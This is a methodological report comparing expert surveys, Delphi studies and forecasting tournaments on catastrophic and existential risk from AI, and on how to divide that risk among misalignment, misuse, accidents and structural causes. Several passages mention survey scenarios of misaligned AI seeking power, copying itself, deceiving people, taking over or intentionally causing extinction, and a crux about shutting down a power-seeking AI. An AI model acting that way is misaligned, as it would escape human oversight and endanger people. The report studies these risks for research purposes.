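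Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners, most of whom have worked for the US government. Misuse by adversaries came first among threats to the country, with 72% putting it in their top three. But their median estimate of the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%. They also estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, as a single total. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which announced the results, a catastrophe meant at least ten million deaths, and 40% of respondents put the chance at 5% or more. The ranking of threats can't be used to divide that total among causes, since someone can rank misuse first because it is already happening and still think that most of the deaths would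 come from something else.

The nearest recent equivalent concerns far smaller disasters. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked forecasters what might cause an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They most often expected errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Military systems came next, and deliberate weaponisation of AI by people ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. Accidents are therefore near the top at this threshold, although the 2020 survey had no scenario for them. Both the high ranking and the omission are probably reasonable, because power cuts and crashes can easily kill 50 people, but it is hard to see one ending civilisation without a war or something else on top.

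One of the organisers of the 2020 survey later wrote that interviews might have worked better than a questionnaire. An interviewer has since asked 17 AI safety experts for the most likely way AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Seven accepted the scenario of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly argued against it. The others had not necessarily rejected it, because the interviews did not all cover the same topics. Like the ranking of threats, these counts therefore do not divide the risk among causes.

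The interviews do show how much detail the category labels leave out. Alex Turner, one of the two who argued against the usual story, thought AI might take over, but only because a person had told it to, which counts here as misuse. Nora Belrose put the probability of a takeover at around 1% and of a permanent concentration of wealth and power at around 5%. Gillian Hadfield was concerned about AI systems that cannot follow social and legal rules. If banks and courts came to depend on them, people might stop trusting those institutions, and the economy could collapse in a way that is very hard to reverse. Her scenario has elements of accident and structural risk but no rebellious AI, and a respondent in 2020 would have had to put a scenario like this under "other".

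### AI safety leaders in 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, surveyed attendees. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

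The organisers did not ask respondents to divide this risk by threat. They did ask whether the field should put more or less effort into each kind of risk than it does now, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Takeover by people using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored highest at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. People who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

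The question was about changes from current spending, and the field already spends heavily on misalignment, so we can't conclude from the answers that these leaders now think misuse is the larger danger. One respondent said their answers reflected which problems seemed most neglected. Another wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it, a reason that has little to do with the size of the danger. There was also some confusion about whether the total budget was fixed, in which case more spending on one problem would mean less on another.

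One critic also argued that the guest list favoured a particular circle within AI safety, and that widely read memos at the event had promoted takeover by humans as a priority. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos. The summaries of those memos are the closest the event came to dividing the risk among causes. They describe broad agreement that dangers from AI that does as it is told, such as concentration of power, "could be equally important to alignment". Importance depends on how bad an outcome is and how much anyone can do about it, as well as on its probability, so the statement only weakly supports a numerical split. If equal importance did mean equal probability, misalignment would get about half the risk, as it did from the median respondent in 2020.

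The wording of the total is also ambiguous, because it is unclear whether a permanent dictatorship counts as "human disempowerment". Most people would have no power, but the dictator is human and would still have it. Respondents who thought a dictatorship did not count would have left out the risk that most respondents wanted more work on, so their totals would consist mainly of misalignment. The comments show that people read the phrase in several ways. Some did not count a future without humans in charge as disempowerment if human values still shaped it. One put extinction alone below 10%, but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

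### Asking about misalignment by itself

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, many at the same organisations as in the 2020 survey. Forty-four answered. The second question, which is more useful here, asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%.

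This is an absolute probability for something very like misalignment, but Bensinger did not ask for the total risk from AI, so there is nothing to divide it by. The total from the 2020 survey cannot be used instead, because its median was about 10%, which would make misalignment 300% of the risk. Some of the gap may be due to who chose to answer, and some to the wording. A future that is pleasant but far below what was possible could count as "drastically less than it could have been", and one respondent reported choosing an answer between the one for that reading and the one for the destruction of the world. Another answered 50%, but said that 15% would be closer on a narrow reading that left out futures where AI never becomes advanced enough to help. A cause's share of the risk is reliable only when the same people estimate both the risk from that cause and the total.

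In his other question, Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety. In a note, he told respondents to compare the real world with one where civilisation made a huge effort, for instance ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years before anyone built human-level AI, and everything else stayed the same. Estimating the share of risk a narrow-only regime would cover requires a similar counterfactual, but with general agents removed instead of research added. The median answer was 20%, below the 30% for misalignment.

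Some respondents' two answers differed by much more than that. One person gave 90% for misaligned AI but only 20% for the lack of research, on the grounds that research was necessary but far from enough. Another gave 5% for misalignment and 10% for the lack of research, because such a large research effort might also solve coordination failures unrelated to misaligned systems. For both of them, the risk assigned to a cause was a bad guide to how much a particular remedy would achieve. Respondents also had trouble holding everything else constant. One pointed out that a civilisation willing to do all that research would surely put far more into governance too. Anyone asked to imagine a world that has given up general agents would face the same difficulty, and might credit the ban with safety that came from the good sense of the people who passed it.

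### What language models answer

The newest numbers come from AI systems. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used the wording of a 2023 survey of AI researchers to ask 241 language models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each model then had to choose the most likely primary cause from the four categories of Hendrycks and colleagues, shown in random order. Kauk ran every query five times.

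The median estimate was 10%, and nine in ten models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. Rogue AI, the category closest to misalignment, was the cause in 88% of answers. An AI race was the cause in 10%, organisational failures in 1%, and malicious use in 0% after rounding.

The 88% is the proportion of answers that named rogue AI, which is different from the share of the risk attributed to it. Each answer had to name one cause, so a model that assigned 40% of the risk to rogue AI and 20% to each of the other three causes would name rogue AI every time, and the tally would be 100%. With four options, a cause can rank first with barely more than a quarter of the risk. If every answer that named rogue AI gave it only that much, and the other answers gave it none, its average share would be about 22%. If the answers that named it gave it all of the risk, and the others gave it just under half,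 the average would be about 94%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the tally alone rules out little between them.

Asking for one cause also hides cases with several. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that competitive pressure may weaken safeguards, while dependence on AI leaves people with fewer ways to intervene. Kauk told the models in the prompt that the causes can interact, but still made them choose one. The prompt also referred to the disempowerment of the whole species. A human dictator would not obviously bring that about, so the wording may have steered the models away from malicious use before they reached the list of causes.

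A larger problem is that the 241 models give far fewer than 241 independent opinions. They learned from much of the same text, which may well include the 2023 survey and its results. In 18% of the answers, the explanation mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or the like. Kauk considers the models' position unlikely to be an independent judgement. The answers from researchers who were asked the same question in 2023 also varied five times as much as the models' answers.

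Shared training text could produce the 88% even if the people who wrote it thought misalignment was only half the risk. The 2020 survey's organisers observed that most discussion of existential risk from AI was about misaligned systems taking control, and that the "Superintelligence" scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others. A model trained on that discussion would learn which danger people write about most, which may not be the one they think most likely. As a partial test, Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates and seeing whether their answers persist.

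Questions about what worries people can produce the opposite result. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers said they were most worried about out-of-control AI that threatens human existence. This is compatible with the models' answers, and it is no better as an estimate of how much of the risk comes from each source. A researcher can worry most about something AI is doing this year and still believe that a system nobody could control would be the most likely cause if AI ever wiped out humanity.

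## What do surveys show that rate each danger separately?

A survey can also ask about each danger separately, without requiring the answers to add up to 100%. Two large surveys of experts do this, one of AI researchers in general and one of specialists in AI risk. Both are much bigger than the 2020 questionnaire, but dividing one answer by another to get source shares would give misleading results for either survey.

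### A narrower danger with a higher probability

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. The invitation described its topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply. About 15% of those contacted took part. Only one in ten said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so most were not career specialists like those in the 2020 survey.

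Near the end of the survey, each participant saw one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The questions differed in the cause or the period. The 2024 preprint of the same paper gives the exact figures.

| What causes the catastrophe | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
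| Future AI advances (the general question) | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI (the loss-of-control question) | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The loss-of-control question covers only some of the outcomes in the general question. Both include extinction that AI advances cause because people cannot control AI, but only the general question includes terrorists wiping out humanity with a virus that an obedient AI helped them design. The narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one, yet its mean estimate was 3.2 points higher and its median was twice as high.

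Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves. The wording probably raised the answers, because with answers this spread out, a 3.2-point gap between the means would arise by chance less than once in a hundred surveys. AI Impacts had also asked both questions in 2022, of about 150 people each, and the means differed in the same direction (15.7% and 20.5%).

The medians make the effect look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. The share of respondents who answered at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%.

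The narrower wording may have drawn higher answers for at least two reasons. Naming a cause makes an event easier to imagine, and people often judge an event more likely when they can picture it. Some respondents may also have assumed that humans would be unable to control AI and estimated only how likely that was to end in extinction, a conditional probability that would be higher. The survey did not test either explanation.

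### Why one answer divided by the other is not a share

Dividing the loss-of-control median by the general median gives loss of control a 200% share of the risk, and dividing the means gives 120%. Neither figure can be right, because one source of risk can't exceed the total.

The survey doesn't establish that loss of control is at least most of the risk, either. Suppose the narrower wording raised people's answers by half. Without that effect, the mean would have been about 13%, and loss of control would be 80% of the total. If the wording doubled the answers, the share would be 60%. Nobody knows the size of the effect, so the survey is compatible with a wide range of shares.

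A ratio below 100% can be just as unreliable. Dividing the mean for the next 100 years by the general mean gives 89%, but this is not a reliable estimate of how much of the risk falls within a century. The same method gave 120% for loss of control, and the gap between the means here is small enough to be chance.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) draws a more careful inference from the three questions. If researchers put the risk within 100 years at 5% or more, the group as a whole can be said to put the risk over all time at 5% or more, because a total risk is at least as large as any part of it. The same reasoning applied to the loss-of-control question would put the total at 10% or more, which is double the median when researchers were asked for the total directly. To be consistent, they would have to raise the total or lower the part, and the survey doesn't show which they would do.

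Even a perfectly consistent answer would not quite give the share for misalignment. "Human inability to control" AI could include a destructive system that somebody released on purpose, which this report counts as misuse. It could also include an automated weapons network that has no aims of its own but that nobody can stop in time, which would be an accident.

### How much the format matters

Another question in the same survey asked participants to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. On the separate extinction questions, where the probabilities didn't have to share a total, the mean answers from people in the same sample were higher, at 14% to 19%.

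The assumption that such machines will exist should, if anything, have raised the 9%. The most likely explanation is that respondents assigned less probability to the worst outcome because they had to leave room for four others. If so, surveys that ask about each danger separately will tend to get higher probabilities than surveys that ask people to divide a total among several outcomes.

Wording changed other answers more. Researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when the question covered every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues conclude that the answer to any single question may be a poor guide, even when averaged over many people.

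They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was put. The lower estimates came from people who first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its results. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole-number percentage would type 0 or 1, not 5, and many respondents gave answers far above 5. This is a good defence of the 5% median, but it is less helpful for comparing two dangers, because even a modest wording effect can change their ratio, as the loss-of-control question shows.

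The phrase "extinction or disempowerment" is as ambiguous here as it was in the 2026 survey of AI safety leaders. AI Impacts acknowledges that it cannot tell how much probability respondents put on each outcome, and that the two words may bring different causes to mind. Respondents may think of an engineered virus or a hostile machine when they read "extinction", and of a slow loss of influence over institutions when they read "disempowerment".

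*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used an adapted version of the general question. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. This gap can't be attributed to any single cause because the surveys differed in several ways. The audience had chosen to attend, their question had an extra qualification in brackets, and they picked a range instead of typing a number. They also answered after more than two years of further AI progress.

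### What researchers are concerned about

AI Impacts also asked 1,345 of the participants how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Eight scenarios relate to the four sources. The other three (biased decisions, less contact between people, and a loss of meaning once machines do most work) are serious but not catastrophic.

| Source | Scenario | Rank by "extreme" concern | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
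|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 3 | 73% |
| Misuse | Dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 5 | 73% |
| Misuse or structural risk | AI makes it easy to spread false information | 1 | 86% |
| Misuse or structural risk | AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 2 | 79% |
| Structural risk | AI worsens economic inequality | 4 | 71% |
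| Structural risk | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 9 | 47% |
| Misalignment | A powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | 7 | 30–71% |
| Misalignment | AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in decisions | 10 | 30–71% |

The paper's text gives only limits for the two misalignment scenarios. Every scenario got more than 30%, and the fifth highest got 71%. None of the eleven scenarios is clearly a catastrophic accident, and the 2020 survey also omitted such accidents.

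Misalignment looks like a middling worry on these ratings, well behind misuse, even though loss of control got the highest probability on the extinction questions. These results are compatible because, as Grace and colleagues point out, a scenario can deserve concern for being likely or for being disastrous, and the ratings do not separate the two.

How a survey asks about concern also matters, because people can take a danger seriously when it is raised without bringing it up themselves. Responsible AI UK analysed researchers' worries in their own words, and existential risk was not among the top ten. The AI Impacts survey described a misalignment catastrophe and asked respondents to rate it, and at least three in ten considered it a substantial or extreme concern.

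These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but in October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon". Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, about 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ, so the change may be smaller than it looks, and a preference for slowing down does not show which danger people have in mind.

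### Twenty-four risks, rated one at a time

The survey of specialists is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The study's leaders, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds.

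The experts rated the 24 risks in MIT's AI Risk Repository, which groups them into seven domains. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected it to get within five years. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage of another kind, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so environmental harm had 34 raters and misalignment had 125.

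They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
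| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

The starting figure for misalignment is approximate because it is calculated from a reported fall of 8 percentage points, to 9%. The intervals are wide enough that the order of the five risks is uncertain. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, every risk still had at least a 5% chance.

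These probabilities are very high for a five-year period. Forecasting tournaments gave figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although for far deadlier disasters. Saeri and colleagues accept that their experts are not trained forecasters, that worried people may have been more willing to take part, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. Asking about each risk separately probably raised the figures further, as it seems to have done in the AI Impacts survey. The absolute numbers are therefore doubtful, and the comparison between risks is more useful.

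### Sorting the risks into the four sources

The count used here leaves out seven of the 24 risks, which belong to the domains on discrimination, privacy and misinformation. It also leaves out an eighth, harm to AI systems themselves. The Delphi experts had trouble rating its severity because every category on the scale describes harm to people or their surroundings. The other sixteen can be sorted as follows.

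| Source | Risks in the Delphi study |
|---|---|
| Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Misuse | Weapons and cyberattacks; disinformation and influence; fraud and scams |
| Accident | Lack of capability or robustness; overreliance and unsafe use |
| Structural risk | Power centralization; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm; loss of human agency |
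| More than one | Dangerous capabilities; multi-agent risks; lack of transparency |

Dangerous capabilities had the highest probability in the study. The category covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons, break into computers, plan political strategy or copy themselves. It is also the hardest risk to assign to a single source because, under the definition the experts saw, such abilities may cause mass harm through misuse by malicious people, misaligned systems or accidental system failure.

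Saeri and colleagues classify a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to wield AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could equally come about through misuse, misalignment or accident. But they say that the two categories overlap in practice, and that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could plausibly go in both. The definition of misalignment also overlaps with dangerous capabilities, since it mentions AI systems that use such capabilities to seek power.

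A capability is something a system can do, while a source is the reason harm results. The ability to break into a power grid is the same whether a criminal directs it or an AI agent uses it for its own aims. Where the 21.5% is counted therefore changes which source looks largest. Counting all of it as misalignment would give misalignment the highest figure in the study, while counting all of it as misuse would leave misalignment at about 17%, slightly behind both weapons and power centralization.

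### Why the percentages cannot be added

The five figures for business as usual add up to about 94%, and all 18 risks that reached 10% add up to at least 180%. At best, such a total is the average number of risk categories in which a catastrophe happens, not the probability that one happens.

A single event can count in several categories. If a race between companies leads one of them to release a misaligned agent that hacks several countries' power grids, experts on competitive dynamics, misalignment and dangerous capabilities could each have included that catastrophe in their estimates.

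Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they expect the risks to be correlated. The separate figures allow a very wide range for that chance. It would be 21.5% if every other catastrophe happened only in worlds that also had one from dangerous capabilities. It would be 85% if 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% probability, and it could be higher still.

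Scaling the figures down to total 100% doesn't turn them into source shares, because the result depends on which categories are listed. Misalignment makes up 18% of the total for the five risks in the table. If dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics are dropped because they overlap with the others, its share rises to 30%, even though the experts' ratings are unchanged. Using all sixteen risks would instead inflate the share for structural risk, because the MIT taxonomy divides it into seven categories and has only one for misalignment.

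The figures for misalignment and power centralization also come from different experts, apart from those who claimed knowledge of several fields, and each group may exaggerate its own subject by a different amount. In one question, however, all the experts saw every risk and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%. Misalignment was not in the top five, even though its estimated probability of catastrophe was close to that of power centralization.

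One explanation is that the people who know most about misalignment are also unusually worried about it. Another is that concern measures something other than the chance of catastrophe, as in the AI Impacts survey. The second has some support, because overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for expected severity.

### What a low threshold and a short horizon do to misalignment

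A million deaths would be a terrible disaster, but it is about one eight-thousandth of humanity, and the world has recovered from losses of more than $100 billion. Many kinds of AI disaster could pass this threshold, including a wave of cyberattacks or an unintended financial crash. Misalignment differs from the other dangers mainly in the chance that people never recover, so it stands out less at a low threshold than at the existential level.

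The effect is visible within the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by mean severity, which averages over all five levels of harm. False information was among the top five and misalignment was not. But the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 12.8% for false information and about 17% for misalignment. They evidently expected false information to do moderate or severe harm, and put more of misalignment's probability at both ends of the scale. This fits their written comments, in which some thought misalignment implausible with current systems and others thought it unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic".

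Raising the threshold from a million deaths to existential catastrophe would probably widen the gap. Misalignment, at 17%, makes up 45% of the combined figure for misalignment and weapons, with weapons at 21%. If a misalignment catastrophe were ten times as likely as a weapons catastrophe to be permanent, misalignment would make up 89% of the existential risk from the two, or 62% if it were twice as likely.

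Power centralization is a partial exception. The severity scale counts "authoritarian lock-in" as a catastrophe, and a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can remove is existential by most definitions. Saeri and colleagues say it may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Some of the 18% for power centralization is therefore already existential risk, but we can't tell how much, because the category also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. The 17% for misalignment also covers a mixture of outcomes. One expert warned that even minor misalignment could cost billions if it affected many agents at once, and enough of these losses would pass the financial threshold even if nobody lost control of anything important.

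The short horizon, like the low threshold, raises misuse's share of the risk. People already use AI for cyberattacks, so a disaster from misuse could happen in any of the five years. A takeover would need systems that are capable of one and in a position to carry it out, and the years before those conditions are met add little to the risk. In the 2023 survey, researchers put even odds on machines outperforming people at everything by 2047. Progress since then has been faster than they expected, so less of the misalignment risk now lies beyond 2030 than their answers would imply, but probably still a good part of it. The short horizon also reduces the share from slow structural risks, because a society that hands its decisions to machines over thirty years may not suffer a catastrophe in the first five.

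Misalignment comes close to the leading risks in the Delphi study despite both disadvantages. This suggests that it would make up a larger share of existential risk over a century, unless the specialists who rated it tend to exaggerate much more than those who rated the other risks.

### What the two scenarios leave out

The experts thought that, compared with business as usual, mitigations would cut the risk of catastrophe by 58% for competitive dynamics, 47% for misalignment, 43% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 39% for power centralization. This comparison superficially resembles a measure of dependence, since both concern how much of a risk would remain if something changed.

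These percentages can't be used to estimate dependence, because the scenarios don't specify which measures would be taken. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. A ban on general agents would also work differently from most of those policies. It could remove nearly all of the misalignment risk, while ordinary mitigations remove about half. But it might reduce the risk from weapons and cyberattacks less than ordinary mitigations do, because it would leave chatbots and narrow design tools available, whereas better safeguards and tighter access would also apply to those tools.

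The study's design would suit the question, however. Each expert rated the same risk twice, on the same scale and with the same threshold, and only the state of the world changed. A third rating, for a world with narrow AI and chatbots but no general agents, would directly measure how much each risk depends on general agents. The overlap between categories would matter much less, because each risk would be compared only with itself.

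## What do forecasters' numbers say about misuse and loss of control?

Forecasters estimate the same kind of probability as survey respondents, but they usually spend much longer on each estimate, write down their reasons, and answer questions with an exact threshold and deadline. Most forecasting exercises on AI risk collect only a total probability. But the question wording and written reasons often show which sources of risk it includes, and in one small study the same people estimated misuse and misalignment separately.

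### What the 2022 tournament counted as AI risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. Eighty-nine were superforecasters (generalists with a strong record on short-range questions), and 80 were experts on particular dangers. They debated in teams and could win money for persuasive arguments. Because no one could be paid for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

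The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. For extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the figures were 0.38% and 3%.

Both pairs of figures combine several sources of risk. In their written reasons, some teams counted nuclear war caused by armed forces relying on AI, and others counted a new pathogen that an AI develops or releases. The main tournament had no question on engineered pathogens because the institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas, so participants answered one in a separate survey. Someone who feared an AI-designed virus may therefore have counted it under AI, pathogens or both.

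Misalignment probably accounts for a larger share of the extinction figure than of the catastrophe figure. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, nearly twice the chance they gave AI, but thought nuclear weapons only about a tenth as likely as AI to cause extinction. On these numbers, an AI catastrophe ends in extinction about one time in six, and a nuclear one about one time in a hundred. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that the difference may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. A virus or a war can't do that, even if AI helped to start it.

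### The same people on misuse and misalignment

In April and May 2023 the institute brought sceptics and concerned experts together for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours on the project. The eleven concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, spent a median of 31 hours. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

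AI counted as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers would believe the catastrophe could not have happened without AI developments after 2022. This tests whether AI was a necessary cause. The covered share requires the same kind of test, but with only general agents removed rather than all recent AI. An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war would count if AI had made it possible. One sceptic, who took part under the alias Blake, found it hard to think of anything short of an asteroid strike that could kill 60% of humanity this century without AI playing a major part.

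The definition of existential catastrophe covered only extinction and collapses in which, for a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. It excluded permanent AI rule over billions of comfortable people and permanent dictatorship. One member of the concerned group lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that leave people alive, so the drop does not reflect a lower risk of losing control.

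At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about separate outcomes by 2100, including six bad ones. Some of the sceptics' medians below are slightly more precise than the published ones because they were calculated using the ratio between the two groups, which the report also gives.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| People intentionally use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.028% |
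| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.015% |
| AI causes extinction that neither people nor AI intended | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, cut the population by more than half, short of extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Most people's lives become very bad, mainly because people use AI to do harm | 2% | 4% |
| Most people's lives become very bad, mainly without human intent | 1% | 2.5% |

Misuse makes up about 3% of the concerned group's estimated extinction risk, and intentional extinction by AI about 77%. For the sceptics, the shares are about 53% and 28%. The remaining fifth or so in each group is unintended extinction, which is hard to classify. The organisers' examples include mass failure of critical infrastructure, which is an accident, and profit-maximising AI systems that emit so much carbon dioxide that most of the Earth becomes uninhabitable, which looks more like misalignment.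 Counting all unintended extinction as misalignment would raise misalignment's share to about 97% for the concerned group and 47% for the sceptics.

Including the less severe outcomes changes the concerned group's split more than the sceptics'. Misuse's share of the total rises to 11–32% for the concerned group and 53–67% for the sceptics, depending on who is responsible for the population collapse. The sceptics gave an AI-enabled dystopia run by people a higher probability than the concerned group did.

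These shares are calculated from medians, which need not add up to the median for the total. The sceptics' six medians add up to 7.6%, which matches their median answer for the chance of any of the six before 2100. The concerned group's add up to 23.5%, but their median answer to the same question was 35%. Each group had only eleven people, and the sceptics' extinction estimates are so small that the gap between 0.028% and 0.015% may mean nothing. One sceptic doubled an overall forecast because most other people's were higher, and another moved a decimal point "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

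The concerned group's median was 18 times the sceptics' for extinction through misuse, 300 times for unintended extinction by AI and 800 times for intentional extinction by AI. Even if the sceptics' figures are several times too high or too low, the two groups disagree far more about misalignment than about misuse. Someone who moved from one group to the other would therefore change their view of where the risk comes from as well as how large it is.

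### What would change their minds

The organisers also looked for cruxes, the questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would shift people's forecasts the most. Each group's top crux was whether people who already thought like them would change their minds. The sceptics' next strongest cruxes were whether a technology able to kill everyone was on the way, whether an AI would swing an election on its own, and whether developers would have to shut down an expensive AI because it sought power. The lethal technology would raise the risk from misuse as well as misalignment, since a person could use it too. The election and shutdown cruxes concern AI that acts on its own aims. If an AI swung an election, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.5%.

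The concerned group's cruxes were mostly about alignment. Their median would fall from 25% to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem accepted a theoretical solution to it. This suggests that roughly nine-tenths of the risk they estimated depends on misalignment, in line with the table. The same solution would not change the sceptics' median. A war between major powers would raise the concerned group's median to 40%, presumably because it would make a careful transition to advanced AI harder, so they too saw a structural cause of risk.

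The fall from 25% to 2% is weaker evidence than it looks. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants imagined everything else that would probably be true in such a world, rather than changing one fact and holding the rest constant. Conditional answers were also unstable. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group treated AI killing large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030 as one of the worst signs. After about an hour, the group's median member took it as a good sign, though individual estimates of the risk after such events ran from 6% to 90%.

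The two groups' totals were much closer over a thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one of the six bad outcomes would happen in that time, and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group put most of this before 2100, while the sceptics put 12% on the following century and 20% on the eight centuries after that. The median date by which the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

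Forecasters who agree on totals may still disagree about sources, because nobody divided the later risk between misuse and misalignment. But judging by the dates, part of the sceptics' emphasis on misuse seems to come from the 2100 deadline. One sceptic, alias James, said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd to 24th centuries, because it would take time to build a superintelligent AI, time for it to become misaligned, and a long time for it to try to kill everyone.

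### Crowd forecasts and a chain of premises

Metaculus has a question on global catastrophe much like the tournament's. According to Astral Codex Ten, its users' estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause rose from 30% in summer 2022 to 38% by July 2023. Their estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% over the same period, so AI's share of the total went from a fifth to about two-fifths. The tournament's superforecasters estimated 2.13% for AI and 9% for all causes, which makes AI's share about a quarter.

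The Metaculus forecasts don't separate misuse from misalignment, so we can't tell which danger the site's users had come to fear more. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two dates, and their release could have made either danger look worse. The site is popular with people who worry about existential risk, which probably explains part of the gap between its 15% and the superforecasters' 2.13%.

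Forecasters can estimate the risk from misalignment alone by working through the premises of Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. One of the 2023 sceptics did this and got about a hundredth of their direct forecast of 0.2% for an AI catastrophe of any kind, or roughly 0.002%. The sceptic explained that they had hedged the direct forecast somewhat upward, because the future is so uncertain and because they disliked answering zero, so the two figures don't show that misalignment was 1% of the risk they saw.

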